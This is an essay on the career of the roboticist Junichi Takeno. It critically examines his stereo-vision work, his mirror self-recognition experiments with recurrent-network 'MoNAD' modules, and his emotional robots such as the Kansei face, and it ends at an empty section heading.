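# Junichi Takeno: career and research on robot consciousness

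## Education, robot vision and the turn to consciousness

Junichi Takeno is a Japanese roboticist who worked at Meiji University, a private university in Tokyo, until March 2021. Outside robotics, he is known for a small robot that, by his account, recognised its own image in a mirror in 2004. In *A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition*, Takeno writes of having "created a program that achieved such awareness". He calls the result a "conscious robot". The claim reached the general public in December 2005 through the Discovery News report *Robot Demonstrates Self Awareness* (Staedter, 2005). Takeno was 55 by then and had spent much of the previous quarter-century working on how to keep a vehicle with two cameras from hitting obstacles.

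### Degrees, posts and offices

Takeno was born in Tokyo on 1 August 1950, according to the one-page CV at the back of his booklet *The Self-Aware Robot* (Takeno, 2006). He took his doctorate in engineering at Meiji University in 1979, according to his publisher Routledge's biography, and later became a professor in the university's Department of Computer Science. His entry in KAKEN, the database of Japan's public research grants, *武野 純一 TAKENO Jyunichi*, lists him as associate professor in the science and engineering faculty for the fiscal years 1996 and 1997 and as full professor from 1998 to 2000, so his promotion came around April 1998, when he was 47.

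None of these three records contains his first degree, the title of his thesis or the date Meiji first hired him. The database lists posts only for years when he had a grant, so his appointments in Japan are missing for the seventeen years between his doctorate and 1996. Takeno dates his start in robotics to around 1980, after the doctorate, so his thesis may well have been on something else.

According to his CV, Takeno also worked at Karlsruhe University in Germany, as a visiting professor in 1989 and a guest professor in 1994. The publisher's shorter biography includes only the second post, probably because the first was cut for length. In 1996 he published a paper on stereo vision with Ulrich Rembold, a Karlsruhe roboticist.

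Takeno held most of his professional posts in the Robotics Society of Japan. He became an editor of its international journal in 1991, and from 1998 to 2000 he was a trustee and chaired the editing committee of its journal *Advanced Robotics*. He was also general chair of an international conference on mechatronics in 1994, and in 2000 he became president of the Asian sub-commission of IFToMM, the international federation for the science of mechanisms and machines. He was later a founding member of a society for "biologically inspired cognitive architectures", a field much closer to his later research on robot consciousness.

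The Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers gave Takeno a centennial award in 1997. The other prizes in his CV are best-paper awards from conferences between 2003 and 2005, the last for a paper on a "conscious robot" that he wrote with Tohru Suzuki and Keita Inaba. He received the society posts and the 1997 award while he was still working on vision and vehicles, so he was already well established in Japanese robotics when he began to publish his ideas about consciousness.

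### How two cameras measure distance

Kuhl (2005), in *Comparison of Stereo Matching Algorithms for Mobile Robots*, calls depth maps essential for navigation and avoiding obstacles. A depth map is an image that records the distance to each point. One camera cannot measure these distances directly, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same area of the image. Two cameras can measure them as two eyes do, by comparing views from slightly different positions.

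Mount the cameras side by side, pointing the same way, a distance B apart. A post in front of them then appears in slightly different places in the two pictures, and the nearer the post, the bigger the shift. If the post stands Z metres ahead and X metres to the right of the left camera, it lands fX/Z pixels from the centre of the left image, where f is the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. In the right image it lands at f(X − B)/Z. Subtract one from the other and X drops out. The shift, which engineers call the disparity d, equals fB/Z, and so

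Z = f × B / d.

Suppose, for illustration, that f is 800 pixels and the cameras are 20 centimetres apart. A shift of 40 pixels means the post is 800 × 0.2 / 40 = 4 metres away. If the computer measures 39 pixels instead, it gets 4.1 metres, a harmless error. At 16 metres the shift is only 10 pixels, and the same one-pixel error gives 17.8 metres. Stereo vision is accurate close up but quickly gets worse with distance, so it suits a slow vehicle better than a fast one.

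Matching points between the two images is harder than the arithmetic. The computer must decide which spot in the right image shows the same piece of the world as a given spot in the left, and it can go wrong in at least two ways. It can confuse repeated features, such as the pickets of a fence. If the pickets lie 10 pixels apart in the image and the program pairs each one with its neighbour, it measures a shift of 50 pixels instead of 40 and places the fence at 3.2 metres instead of 4. Matching also fails when a near object hides part of the background from only one camera, because that part has no correct match. Such errors matter on a moving robot. Kumano, Ohya and Yuta (2000), in *Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Mobile Robot using Stereo Vision Sensor*, tried to save computing time by skipping the search for matching points. Their method was fast, but it detected ghost objects, and they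 had to devise a remedy.

Takeno was working on this by 1991, when he, Shin'ogi and colleagues presented *Realization of a 3D vision mobile robot that can avoid collision*, on a robot meant to avoid moving obstacles, at a conference in Sacramento. The fullest account of his approach comes from a project funded by two small government grants, 1.8 million yen for fiscal 1996 and 1.3 million for 1997. *野外自律移動ロボットAFVのための視覚システムと実環境の理解* (roughly, "A vision system for the outdoor mobile robot AFV and the understanding of real environments") describes a pair of cameras aligned so that each line of the left image corresponds to one line of the right. To match a point, the system therefore has to search only one line instead of the whole image. One processor chip handled each pair of lines, and several boards could share the work when the matching was heavy.

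Takeno developed two matching methods, which he called PRPS and LDM. He does not describe their steps in the grant reports. LDM, whose Japanese name means something like "stacking of differences", was the more complicated method, but he valued it because it made occlusion and false images easier to handle and represented depth in space directly. He kept as much of the system as he could in software so that he could test and revise the matching procedure without rebuilding the hardware.

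At the end of the first year he reported that the hardware was finished, but it did not work. Takeno (1997) explained a year later, under the same title, that he had put the circuit that digitised the camera signal on one unit and the image analysis on another to reduce the number of parts, and that the connection between them kept producing noise. He decided he could not fix this quickly, so he abandoned that design and built a second version with both functions together, which he was still adjusting when he wrote. He planned to use ten of the chips to compute depth at the full speed of the video signal, though he thought one would be enough for PRPS alone. An earlier version of the system, running somewhat slower than real time, had already steered his test vehicle, the Autonomous Field Vehicle (AFV), around obstacles. He calls those experiments successful but gives no speeds, distances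 or failure counts in the summary.

The title of the grants refers to an "understanding" of the environment. Takeno specified that he meant only finding, in real time, the space ahead through which the vehicle could safely move. This did not include recognising the objects around it, such as telling a tree from a child.

### "Do robots see?"

In *The world has started paying attention to robots with human consciousness*, a first-person essay published by Meiji University in July 2018, Takeno recalls developing cameras as robot eyes around 1980, when desktop microcomputers had just become available. He began to ask himself, "Do robots see?" The machines used the camera to help them avoid obstacles, but he doubted whether this amounted to seeing, and he began to wonder what it means for a person to see. He writes that this led him to consider building a robot with human consciousness. He recalls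 that others ignored the research and even condemned it, but he doesn't name the critics or quote their objections.

This recollection was made nearly forty years after the events, and the papers from the intervening years do little to confirm its dates. Consciousness does not appear in the grant reports of 1996 and 1997. His next grant project, from 1998 to 2000, was a colleague's study that aimed to reconstruct the three-dimensional structure of ants, woodlice and young fish from X-ray microscope images. In the reference list of the 2006 booklet, the earliest papers on robot consciousness under his own name date from June 2005. He may have considered the question privately for twenty years before publishing on it.

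He also writes that nobody else had such an idea at the time, which is hard to check for 1980. By the time he published on the subject, others certainly had. His own references include Igor Aleksander's *Impossible Minds* (1996), on neurons and consciousness, and *How can a robot have consciousness?* (2000), by Tadashi Kitamura and colleagues. The latter appeared in *Advanced Robotics*, the journal whose editing committee Takeno chaired from 1998 to 2000.

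Part of Takeno's ambition went back to his childhood. In a German podcast interview, transcribed in *Roboter werden bald ein Bewusstsein besitzen* (2021) ("Robots will soon have consciousness") by Wendland, Lahn and Vetter, he says that roboticists of his generation want to build a kind of Astro Boy, the robot child of Japanese comics and cartoons. He recalls feeling as a schoolboy that the character was very like himself. He also remembers reading widely when young, including philosophy, psychology, religion and biology.

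Takeno's reading informs his reasons for thinking that an engineer could contribute to the study of consciousness. In the 2006 booklet he describes artificial intelligence as stuck and proposes to study consciousness by constructing something like it in a robot with a body, which he considers safer and easier than dissecting brains. He takes his method from the German philosopher Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, whom he explains "to the extent that I understand it". In Takeno's account, a researcher starts from a subjective hunch, checks it against phenomena and revises it until others can agree. That sounds more like ordinary hypothesis testing than like Husserl, whose method was to describe experience from within while setting aside questions about the outside world. But it does explain why Takeno builds robots, since other people can inspect a hunch once it has been turned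 into a working program. In *Professor Jun’ichi Takeno* (2017), an interview with the Moscow university MEPhI, he said that many people reject this approach on principle and that he thinks they are wrong, though he called his own explanations hypotheses.

Takeno says that a reflection in a shop window gave him the idea that made an experiment possible. In the interview with Wendland and colleagues, he describes walking through Freiburg with his family on a dark, rainy Sunday evening, looking for a restaurant. He saw another Asian family coming quickly towards them from the right, along the shopfronts, then realised it was his own family reflected in the unlit glass. He reasoned that a silhouette has no particular features, so he must have recognised them by their movement, and that this might also explain how a two-year-old comes to recognise itself in a mirror. He gives no year. Freiburg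 is in the same part of Germany as Karlsruhe, so this could have happened during either of his stays in Karlsruhe or on a later visit.

The episode is weak evidence, because he could see the silhouettes well enough to take them for an Asian family, and their number and location could also have helped. But it was an excellent suggestion for an engineer. A reflection stops and turns when its owner does, with no delay, while a stranger does so only by chance or by copying, which takes time. A robot with very crude sensors can measure this difference.

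### The mirror test and recurrent networks

Psychologists already had a test for self-recognition in animals, which Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970 with chimpanzees. The experimenter lets the animal get used to a mirror, then anaesthetises it. Conscious-Robots' *Can a robot pass the mirror test?* describes the usual next step as putting an odourless spot of paint on the animal's forehead, where it cannot see the spot directly. If the animal later looks in the mirror and reaches for its own forehead instead of the glass, it has used the reflection to learn something about its own body. Some researchers regard this as one of the best available tests of self-consciousness, but others argue that an animal might connect the image with its body without having any wider idea of itself.

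Takeno calls recognising one's own image in a mirror "mirror image cognition". His test doesn't use paint, as Gallup's does. The robot has to compute from movement alone whether the thing in front of it is moving as it moves. This is arguably easier than Gallup's task, because the robot doesn't have to learn anything about its body that it could learn only from the mirror.

To compare its own movement with what it sees, a robot needs some record of what it has just done. Takeno used recurrent neural networks to provide this record. An artificial neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the desired outputs. In the simplest kind of network, numbers pass only from input to output, and the same input always produces the same output. In a recurrent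 network, some of the outputs return as inputs at the next step, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs. For example, if a unit adds its current input to half of its previous output, the inputs 1, 0, 0 produce the outputs 1, 0.5, 0.25. Without the loop, the outputs would be 1, 0, 0.

In a robot, the returning signal can be the robot's own last movement. The network then receives that movement together with the current sensor readings, and it can be trained to respond differently when the two agree. In *Research and Development of Conscious Robot*, Komatsu and Takeno (2010) describe a module of such networks called the MoNAD, or Module of Nerves for Advanced Dynamics. They built it on the belief that consciousness arises when a system keeps its perceptions and actions consistent with each other. Engineers had used recurrent networks for speech and other sequences since around 1990 without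 calling them conscious, so if Takeno's robot had something those systems lacked, it had to come from the way he connected the loops.

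## The robot in front of the mirror, 2003 to 2010

In June 2002 Takeno applied for a Japanese patent on "How to make a consciousness of robot". His method began with a definition of consciousness, which he and Keita Inaba, a colleague at Meiji, first presented at a conference in 2003. Their paper *Consistency between Cognition and Behavior Creates Consciousness* proposed that consciousness is the agreement between what a system perceives and what it does, which would mean that engineers could build it into a robot.

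Inaba and Takeno based the definition on imitation. To copy a wave of the hand, a person has to see the movement and then make the same movement, so perception and action must share information. They found support for this in mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. They also drew on Merlin Donald's theory that human ancestors communicated by imitation long before they could speak. They inferred that self-consciousness grew out of learning by imitation and identified consciousness with the process that makes such learning possible.

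That last step is the weak one. Imitation may well need a close link between seeing and doing, but it doesn't follow that the link is consciousness. A thermostat keeps its heater in agreement with its thermometer, but few people would call it conscious. Mirror neurons are also not enough for recognising oneself, because monkeys have them yet do not normally pass the mirror test, as Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Robot in the mirror*. Suzuki, Inaba and Takeno (2005), in *Conscious Robot That Distinguishes Between Self and Others and Implements Imitation Behavior*, nevertheless wrote that the definition "explains almost all conscious behaviors of humans".

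The work with Inaba also contains the idea behind the mirror experiment. Someone who watches a hand move can compare what they see with the command they would give to make the same movement. Inaba and Takeno conjectured that a large difference means the hand is someone else's and a small one means it is one's own. A mirror image should produce a very small difference.

At that stage they tested only the network. They trained it on simple logical operations and counted the rounds of training it needed. Without a loop from output back to input, learning took 171 rounds. When they switched the loop on once the errors were small, it took 163. When they switched it on too early, the network had still not learned after 1,000 rounds. The gain was slight, but they could now put a looped network into a robot without expecting it to learn more slowly.

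### How one MoNAD works

Takeno's building block was the MoNAD, and Komatsu and Takeno give the clearest account of how it runs. At every step, the module receives an outside signal, such as the robot's infrared sensor readings. It also receives a copy of the movement the robot just made and a code for what the module perceived one step earlier.

One side of the network combines these inputs into a new code for what is happening now, and the other combines them into a command for the motors. Both calculations run through the same group of units in the middle, so training that changes how the module classifies a movement can also change how it responds. Komatsu and Takeno regard these shared units as the core of the module. The module then sends the motor command and keeps a copy for the next step. It also keeps a copy of the new perception code, unless a higher MoNAD replaces that code to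 steer the module.

If the robot has been standing still opposite a second robot that begins to back away, its sensors register a growing distance while the stored signals still represent "I stopped" and "it stopped". A properly trained module should then produce the code for "it is backing away" and the command to reverse. On the next step, that command returns as an input, so the network has information about both robots' movements at once.

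The researchers had to teach the module this behaviour by supplying the right answer for each sample input, so the robot did not work out for itself that it should imitate. This is hard to reconcile with Takeno's 2008 requirement that a mirror robot should help explain how children come to recognise their reflection at about two. His experiments do not follow the robot through any such change.

For the mirror experiments, Takeno put three MoNADs into a Khepera II, a small commercial robot. The imitation module classified the behavior of whatever was in front of the robot and sent the motors the matching command. The distance module made the robot withdraw when the other object was close and advance when it was far away. These two modules can conflict when a partner advances and comes very near, because the first calls for an advance and the second for a retreat. The settlement module sat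 above both and restricted what they could do. Takeno calls the imitation, distance and settlement modules simple systems of reasoning, feelings and association, respectively, though these names overstate what the modules do.

Another part of the program compared the robot's own movement with the movement it detected. It lit a blue LED when the two agreed and recorded how often this happened as the coincidence rate. If the rate passed a threshold, the program classified the thing in front as the self. This comparison needs only a code for each movement, a counter and a threshold, and it should work with codes from any other kind of controller. Takeno reports no run with an ordinary controller in place of the MoNADs, so his results cannot show that the MoNADs were necessary for recognition.

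### The experiments of 1 September 2004

Takeno dates the successful experiments to 1 September 2004. In each, the robot imitated whatever stood in front of it while the program measured how often the two moved alike. This coincidence rate was about 70% when the robot faced a mirror. The mirror reflected 98% of infrared light, compared with about 85% for a household mirror.

Takeno then replaced the mirror with an almost identical robot, which received its movement commands by cable from the first. The rate fell to about 60%. Finally, he removed the cables and gave the second robot the same MoNAD program, so that each robot imitated the other independently. The rate fell to about 50%. The threshold was 60%, so the program classified the mirror image as the self and the independent robot as another, while the wired robot's rate was about at the threshold.

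None of these rates is 100%. Takeno bases the figure in the title of his 2008 paper on how the rates rank. He treats the wired robot as part of the first robot's body, because it moves on command as a hand or foot does. The mirror image matched the first robot more often than the wired robot did, and he reports that the rates never crossed during the experiments. He concludes that the mirror image is "closer to the self than a part of the self", and that in this sense the robot's recognition is complete.

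Even if the order is reliable, the conclusion does not follow, because people do not judge what belongs to their body only by how closely it follows their movements. A shadow follows its owner more closely than a stiff leg does, but the leg is the part of the body. Takeno himself explains the order by the growing "complexity" of the partner. With the mirror image, the only sources of mismatch are imperfect reflection and sensor noise. The wired robot adds friction and small differences between motors, and the independent robot adds a more complex program of its own. These ordinary sources of mismatch explain the falling rates without reference to a self.

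### What the rates can show

If two robots chose independently and evenly among moving forward, stopping and backing up, they would agree about 33% of the time. All three of Takeno's rates are above that.

But if the robots favour one movement, their movements match by chance more often. If each spends 65% of its time moving forward, 20% backing up and 15% standing still, their movements match by chance 48.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.485). That is close to the 50% Takeno measured for the independent robot. His result could therefore reflect successful imitation or chance, depending on how the robots divided their time, which he does not report.

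He also does not report how many trials he ran or how long they lasted, which matters because his claim depends on gaps of ten percentage points. If each comparison of movements were independent, he would need about 180 in each experiment for the difference between 70% and 60% to be twice its standard error. A robot's successive movements are not independent, so he would need more. A program that compares movements several times a second could collect enough data in a few minutes, and he may well have had enough, but readers cannot check this from the 2008 paper.

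Takeno had already designed a better control. *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot* (Takeno, Inaba and Suzuki, 2005) describes four steps. In the last, the robot imitates another robot that moves at random, to rule out a coincidental match between the robot and whatever is in front of it. This step could have provided a measured rate of chance matches for these robots. In 2008 Takeno picked out "three important experiments" from the several he had performed, but did not include the one with the random robot.

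### The repeat on e-puck robots

In 2010 Takeno and Takashi Komatsu reported repeating the experiment on e-pucks, another make of small robot. The mirror rate rose to about 95%, while the wired robot scored about 76% and the independent one about 49%. They had also added modules for simple emotions, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new robots from that of the new program. They again give no chance baseline or number of trials, but the gap between mirror and wired robot is now wide enough that about 26 independent comparisons in each condition would separate them by the same standard.

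This time, however, the wired robot's rate was temporarily higher than the mirror's, until the two robots' movements drifted apart. If a higher rate means "closer to the self", the wired robot was closer to the self than the reflection was during that time.

In a new experiment, Komatsu and Takeno delayed the commands sent through the cable. The coincidence rate dropped to about 36%, well below that of the independent robot. By Takeno's reasoning, a robot that obeyed the first robot's every command was therefore less a part of it than the independent robot was. The rate evidently depends on timing as well as control, and timing can matter more. Komatsu and Takeno acknowledged that the delay was important but said they had not yet drawn conclusions from it.

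Timing is still a sensible cue, as Takeno had guessed in Freiburg. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that checking whether an image moves in time with oneself may work better than comparing it with a stored picture of oneself, because changes of angle, size or clothing do not affect the timing. They cite a study by Bigelow as evidence that children use this cue. Bigelow showed children pictures of themselves or other infants, moving either in or out of time with the child who was watching.

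### Conflicting accounts

Takeno gave a third set of figures in his 2021 interview with Wendland and colleagues. The table compares them with the published rates.

| What the robot faced | Khepera II, 2004 | e-puck, 2010 | As recalled in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its mirror image | about 70% | about 95% | about 75% |
| A robot it controlled by cable | about 60% | about 76% | about 60% |
| The same, with delayed signals | not reported | about 36% | not mentioned |
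| An independent robot with the same program | about 50% | about 49% | about 50% |

In the interview he said the robots were e-pucks, but his figures are much closer to those for the Khepera II. He had probably merged the two studies in his memory. The order of the rates is the same in all three accounts.

The Discovery News report of December 2005 is harder to reconcile with the other accounts. Staedter wrote that the blue light came on less often at the mirror than in the other experiments. In Takeno's 2008 account, the light came on whenever the movements agreed, so it should have come on most often at the mirror. Staedter may have misunderstood him, or the light may have worked slightly differently in the version he described to her. Takeno is the better authority on his own robot, but his claim depends on how the experiments rank by how often the light came on, and the two accounts disagree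 about that ranking.

The meaning of "70%" also changed. Staedter wrote that the robot understood 70% of the time that the image was itself, and that Takeno hoped to reach 100% in the coming year. In 2008 Takeno declared 100% success while reporting the same 70%, which he now described as the share of the time in which the movements matched. A robot whose movements match its reflection 70% of the time could classify the reflection correctly on every trial if the threshold were 60%. "100% success" would more naturally mean that every classification was correct, but Takeno does not report how many were.

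Takeno wrote that more than 26,000 websites carried the news about the robot within a couple of weeks. On the technology forum Slashdot, many readers of Staedter's report were unimpressed. One objected that self-awareness means knowing that one exists, which is more than spotting a familiar pattern. Another suspected that a robot of a completely different shape could fool Takeno's by copying its movements. A third argued that the robot had merely detected which of two images its own movements affected, and that nobody would have credited it with a sense of self if it had been controlling a traffic light. Takeno responded to such reactions in his pamphlet *The Self-Aware Robot*, published in August 2006, and again in an appendix to his book *Creation of a Conscious Robot* (2012).

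### Objections and Takeno's reply

Raúl Arrabales, writing on Conscious-Robots, accepted that the robots were in some way passing the mirror test but was reluctant to call them self-conscious. He preferred to say they had "a-consciousness" of the image. This is short for access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for information that a system can use to reason and to control what it does. That description is fairer, though it arguably fits much ordinary software too.

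Even saying that Takeno's robot passes the mirror test overstates the result, because the robot never has to find a mark on itself. Hoffmann and colleagues programmed a humanoid robot to do that part of Gallup's test. It learned what its face normally looked like, detected the mark as a difference and reached for it.

Other critics doubt that passing the test would prove much. In *Robot know thyself* (Robohub, 2012), Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, imagines a robot with a camera and a program that compares the view with a stored image of the robot. When the two match, a light comes on to signal "that's me!" Such a robot would be trivial to build, and Winfield thinks the example should make people sceptical of robots that pass the mirror test. He concludes that one has to examine the mechanism inside. He does not mention Takeno.

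Researchers at Yale had already built something almost as simple, using movement instead of appearance. Their humanoid robot Nico compares the motion of an arm in the mirror with the motion of its own. Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot* calls it the first machine capable of identifying its own reflection and quotes its designer, Brian Scassellati, calling the method "this dumb simple algorithm". Takeno also claims to have been first. His reference list dates a paper on self-recognition from motion by Scassellati, Kevin Gold and a colleague to 2004, while his first paper devoted to the mirror experiments appeared in June 2005. Pentti Haikonen, who designs cognitive machines, argued in 2007 that passing the mirror test does not demonstrate self-consciousness, because very simple machinery can pass it.

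Takeno answered Gold and Haikonen together in 2008. He classed their work as an "engineering-based approach", which reaches the goal without explaining human consciousness. He argued that engineers can make a robot that recognises family members and their smiles without giving it anything like human cognition, and that a mirror robot built the same way also explains nothing about consciousness. Takeno had started from a definition of consciousness and derived his program from it. He compared preferring this approach to preferring Copernicus's astronomy over the older Earth-centred system.

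This reply is a major concession, because if a robot without consciousness can recognise its mirror image, then doing so is not evidence of consciousness in Takeno's robot either. His case has to rest on the definition and the MoNAD, and the mirror experiments did not compare either with an alternative.

Takeno also asks whether his robot can tell itself apart from any other robot, and concedes, "No, it can't." If the other robot moved and sensed better than the first, the program would classify it as part of the self. From this he predicts that people would accept an artificial limb as their own if it performed better than the limb they had lost. He adds that no robot, however capable, could outperform the mirror image. But the program applies a threshold rather than ranking the candidates, so a good enough mimic would pass, as the reader on Slashdot had suspected.

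## The laboratory and its robots with emotions

Takeno's group at Meiji, the Robot Science Laboratory, was in Kawasaki, next to Tokyo. Keita Inaba worked with Takeno on the definition of consciousness, and both worked with Tohru Suzuki on the mirror experiments. Suzuki later worked on emotion, with Y. Shirakura in 2006 and R. Igarashi in 2007. Igarashi and Takashi Komatsu worked with S. Torigoe on a 2009 paper about a robot "conscious of its experiences". In 2010 Komatsu repeated the mirror experiments with Takeno, and Soichiro Akimoto worked on how a robot might notice something it had never seen.

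Most of these names appear for only a few years, as one would expect of graduate students. But Komatsu's and Akimoto's papers list only the laboratory's address for them, so it is unclear whether they were students. The publication lists don't include later careers.

Jürgen Manner of Karlsruhe, an outside collaborator, wrote a 2011 workshop paper with Takeno on MoNAD structures in the human brain. Takeno had conjectured in 2008 that the brain contains such structures, because information circulates inside it and between it and the body. This is weak evidence, since almost any theory of the brain includes this circulation.

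The computer science bibliography dblp lists Takeno's papers under two spellings of his name, *Jun'ichi Takeno* and *Junichi Takeno*. Together, the two lists include 27 conference papers on machine consciousness or emotion from 2004 to 2018. All 19 from 2011 onwards appeared at the meetings on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, whose society he had helped to found. The lists are incomplete (they lack the papers with Shirakura and Igarashi, for instance), but they suggest that his later work went mainly to a small circle of specialists.

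### Kansei

The laboratory also built a robot face called Kansei, a Japanese word for sensibility or emotion. It had speech recognition, a loudspeaker, and motors under artificial skin. To turn a word into an expression, its program looked for associations in a database of 430,000 words, which Takeno's team had built from sentences gathered from the internet (Staedter, 2005, *Robot In Touch with Its Emotions*).

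When Kansei heard "fish", the program looked up related words and the strength of each relationship. "Fishing", "aquarium" and "sea" might be directly related to fish, and "restaurant" and "cooking" more indirectly. The program gave values to these associations and to any descriptor in the sentence, such as "fresh" or "rotten". Kansei smiled if the positive values were greater than the negative ones and frowned if they were smaller. In this case it said "Fish is fresh" and smiled.

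Staedter does not give the values, but made-up ones show how the method works. Suppose "sea" scores +2, "fishing" +1, "cooking" +1 and "bones" −2. If the sentence also contains "fresh", which scores +2, the positive total is 6 and the negative total is 2, so Kansei smiles. If "rotten", which scores −3, replaces "fresh", the totals are 4 and 5, so Kansei frowns. The program calculates whether the words around "fish" are mostly pleasant, which requires no liking for fish or experience of eating it.

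Takeno hoped for more, telling Staedter that such a robot might one day find good food in a market and "even research new delicious foods for humankind". His team also wanted to give each robot its own taste, for example by having it extract data from the internet at random intervals. Two robots might then react differently to fish because they had drawn on different sentences, whereas people form their tastes partly from what others say but also by trying food themselves.

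By June 2007 the database had grown to 500,000 words, according to Reuters' *Japanese scientists unveil a robot* (2007). Kansei could now make 36 expressions with 19 moving parts under a silicone mask. It could combine happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise, where before it had chosen only between a smile and a frown. It smiled at "sushi" and frowned at "bomb". When given the word "president", the program found "Bush", "war" and "Iraq" and produced a mixture of fear and disgust.

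That expression reflected what people were writing about presidents in 2007. The database updated itself, so the same word could have produced a different face a few years later even if nothing had happened to Kansei. Reuters wrote in its first sentence that robots may not be able to feel emotions, but the scientists said that this one expressed them.

Staedter described Kansei as already talking in 2005, but Reuters wrote in 2007 that it would gain "speech abilities" in a few years. Takeno may have meant conversation rather than short phrases.

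Takeno told Reuters that he was trying to create a "flow of consciousness" so that the robot could make suitable expressions. In the program, this flow was the movement from one word to the words associated with it. Takeno, Mori and Naito explained the theory behind it in *A Robot with Complex Facial Expressions* (2009). They believed that human consciousness "basically originates from languages" and the associations between words, and that feelings accompany the words.

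The claim that consciousness originates in language is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the mirror robot. Inaba and Takeno had traced self-consciousness to imitation, which they believed came long before speech, and the mirror robot used no language. A robot that only copies movements should not be conscious if consciousness comes from language, while Kansei's database of words is irrelevant if imitation is the source. Language could be a later layer built on imitation, but "originates" suggests that consciousness begins with language. The laboratory was pursuing both ideas at once. In June 2005, Takeno and his co-authors presented the mirror experiments at the same conference where he and Atsushi Ogiso's group presented a "flow of artificial consciousness" for expressing emotion.

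### Pain and solitude in the small robots

The small mirror robots had emotions that did not involve words. Komatsu and Takeno credit the basic design to the papers with Shirakura and Igarashi. Their e-puck ran six MoNADs, one of which imitated whatever was in front of the robot. The "pain" module responded when the robot's front touch sensor detected that it had hit the mirror. The "solitude" module responded when the robot moved so far from the mirror that it lost its image.

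Both modules passed their results to two others, called "pleasant" and "unpleasant", which also took account of whether the imitation was succeeding. The sixth module, for association, combined all this with the result from the imitation module and sent back down instructions that could change the robot's next movement.

A robot that imitates its reflection needs something to interrupt the imitation. When it advances, the reflection advances too, and the robot copies that by advancing again until it hits the mirror. When it backs away, the same process makes it keep backing away until it is out of range. The "pain" module interrupts the first loop and the "solitude" module the second. These modules kept the robot where its sensors worked, which may have helped raise the coincidence rate to 95%, although the earlier robot's distance module already did a similar job.

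Shoubaky and Sharari (2014), in *Learning Efficiency of Consciousness System for Robot Using Artificial Neural Network*, describe an almost identical system in more detail. They worked in Jordan, and dblp lists neither as a co-author of Takeno's. Their "pain" signal comes from the motors. The motor controller compares the set speed with the actual speed. Friction or a collision makes the robot lag, and the module converts the size of the error into one of four three-bit labels, from 000 ("no pain") to 111 ("lots of pain").

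In Shoubaky and Sharari's system, when the robot runs into the mirror, it slows down and the error grows. The "pain" module outputs a stronger label, the "discomfort" module follows, and the association module triggers a retreat. Shoubaky and Sharari trained the system on prepared examples, 32 for each feelings module and 72 for the association module. The "pain" module needed about 900 rounds of training. They had not yet tested the whole system on a robot.

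The code 111 would work just as well if they had labelled it "wheels stuck". Pain similarly makes people stop doing whatever is injuring them, but it also hurts, and nothing in either design explains how a string of bits could produce that feeling.

Komatsu and Takeno wrote that their robot avoided disturbances "consciously" because they had given it feelings. They also reported that it changed its behavior only after it met a disturbance. A toy car that reverses when its bumper hits a wall also reacts only after contact. The researchers hoped a later version would learn what disturbances to expect and act in advance.

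Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned in roughly this way to salivate at a signal that usually came before food. The publisher's summary of Takeno's second book lists "Pavlovian robots" among the book's subjects but does not explain how they worked. Such a robot would presumably learn to back away from a cue, perhaps a colour, that had come before earlier collisions. That would be an advance on the e-puck, though engineers can program this kind of learning without any theory of consciousness.

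### Perceiving the unknown

In *A Study of a Conscious Robot* (2010), Akimoto and Takeno tried to make a robot detect that something was new to it. They trained an e-puck with a camera to advance when it saw green, stop at red and back up at blue. Then they showed it black, which it had not learned. They chose black because it would be easy to identify as unknown, and planned to try more complex colours later.

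The robot took about one picture a second and kept computing until it had identified the color. At each step its MoNAD produced two five-bit codes, one for what it was perceiving and one for what it would do next. In each, three bits stood for the color and two for the robot's own behavior. Akimoto and Takeno calculated the squared differences between the codes and treated cognition and behavior as consistent when the error fell below 0.0002. If the error is an average over the five bits and four match exactly, the fifth can differ by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

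Green, red and blue took three or four computations. Black took five to ten, during which the robot rocked back and forth. The program represented success with a learned colour as "pleasant" and the repeated computations for black as "very unpleasant", and lit an LED marked "pain". Akimoto and Takeno concluded that the robot could perceive a condition it had never experienced.

The idea is sensible. A network that takes unusually long to settle may well be receiving input it was not trained on, and a robot could use the delay as a warning. But the evidence is slight, because the researchers tested only one unknown colour, black, which was the easiest they could find, and did not report how many times they showed it. The slowest learned colour and the fastest trial with black differed by one computation. A program that only checked whether the camera's red, green and blue values were all low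 would also have picked out black.

The measurement also has less to do with behavior than its name suggests. The behavior code is normally a copy of the last perception code, so comparing the two mostly shows whether the network's answer has stopped changing. Akimoto and Takeno call a large difference a gap between cognition and behavior, but it could equally mean that the network has not finished its calculation, and it can occur without the robot doing anything at odds with what it sees.

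Akimoto and Takeno called the resulting state "pain of the heart". The name comes from their explanation of phantom pain, which some people feel in a limb they have lost. They proposed that a mismatch between the brain's picture of the body and the real body produces an unpleasant feeling and then pain. In terms of Takeno's definition of consciousness, the pain occurs when the system loses its consistency. They said "of the heart" because the trouble starts in the part of the system that reasons, whereas bodily pain starts with a physical event such as a collision.

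Some evidence supports the first part of this. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran relieved phantom pain with a mirror box, in which a patient sees the reflection of the remaining limb where the missing one would be. Takeno argued in 2008 that his mirror experiments gave this therapy a physical basis. If restoring a match relieves the pain, a mismatch may well contribute to it. But that evidence comes from patients and does not depend on the robot.

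The inference from phantom limbs to unfamiliar colours is much weaker. People come across things they can't identify all the time, and few of them hurt. Magic tricks depend on a gap between what the audience expects and what it sees, and people pay to watch them. Even if some mismatches cause pain, an account of pain has to explain which ones do, and the number of computations doesn't explain this.

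Takeno generalized this idea in his 2018 essay for Meiji University, writing that people feel pleasure when information flows smoothly through the brain's networks and discomfort when it stagnates, and that a program can replicate both. This is quite a good description of what Akimoto's robot computed. But it is far too broad as a definition of feeling, because a computer waiting for a slow web page would count as feeling discomfort.

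### Models of illness and illusion

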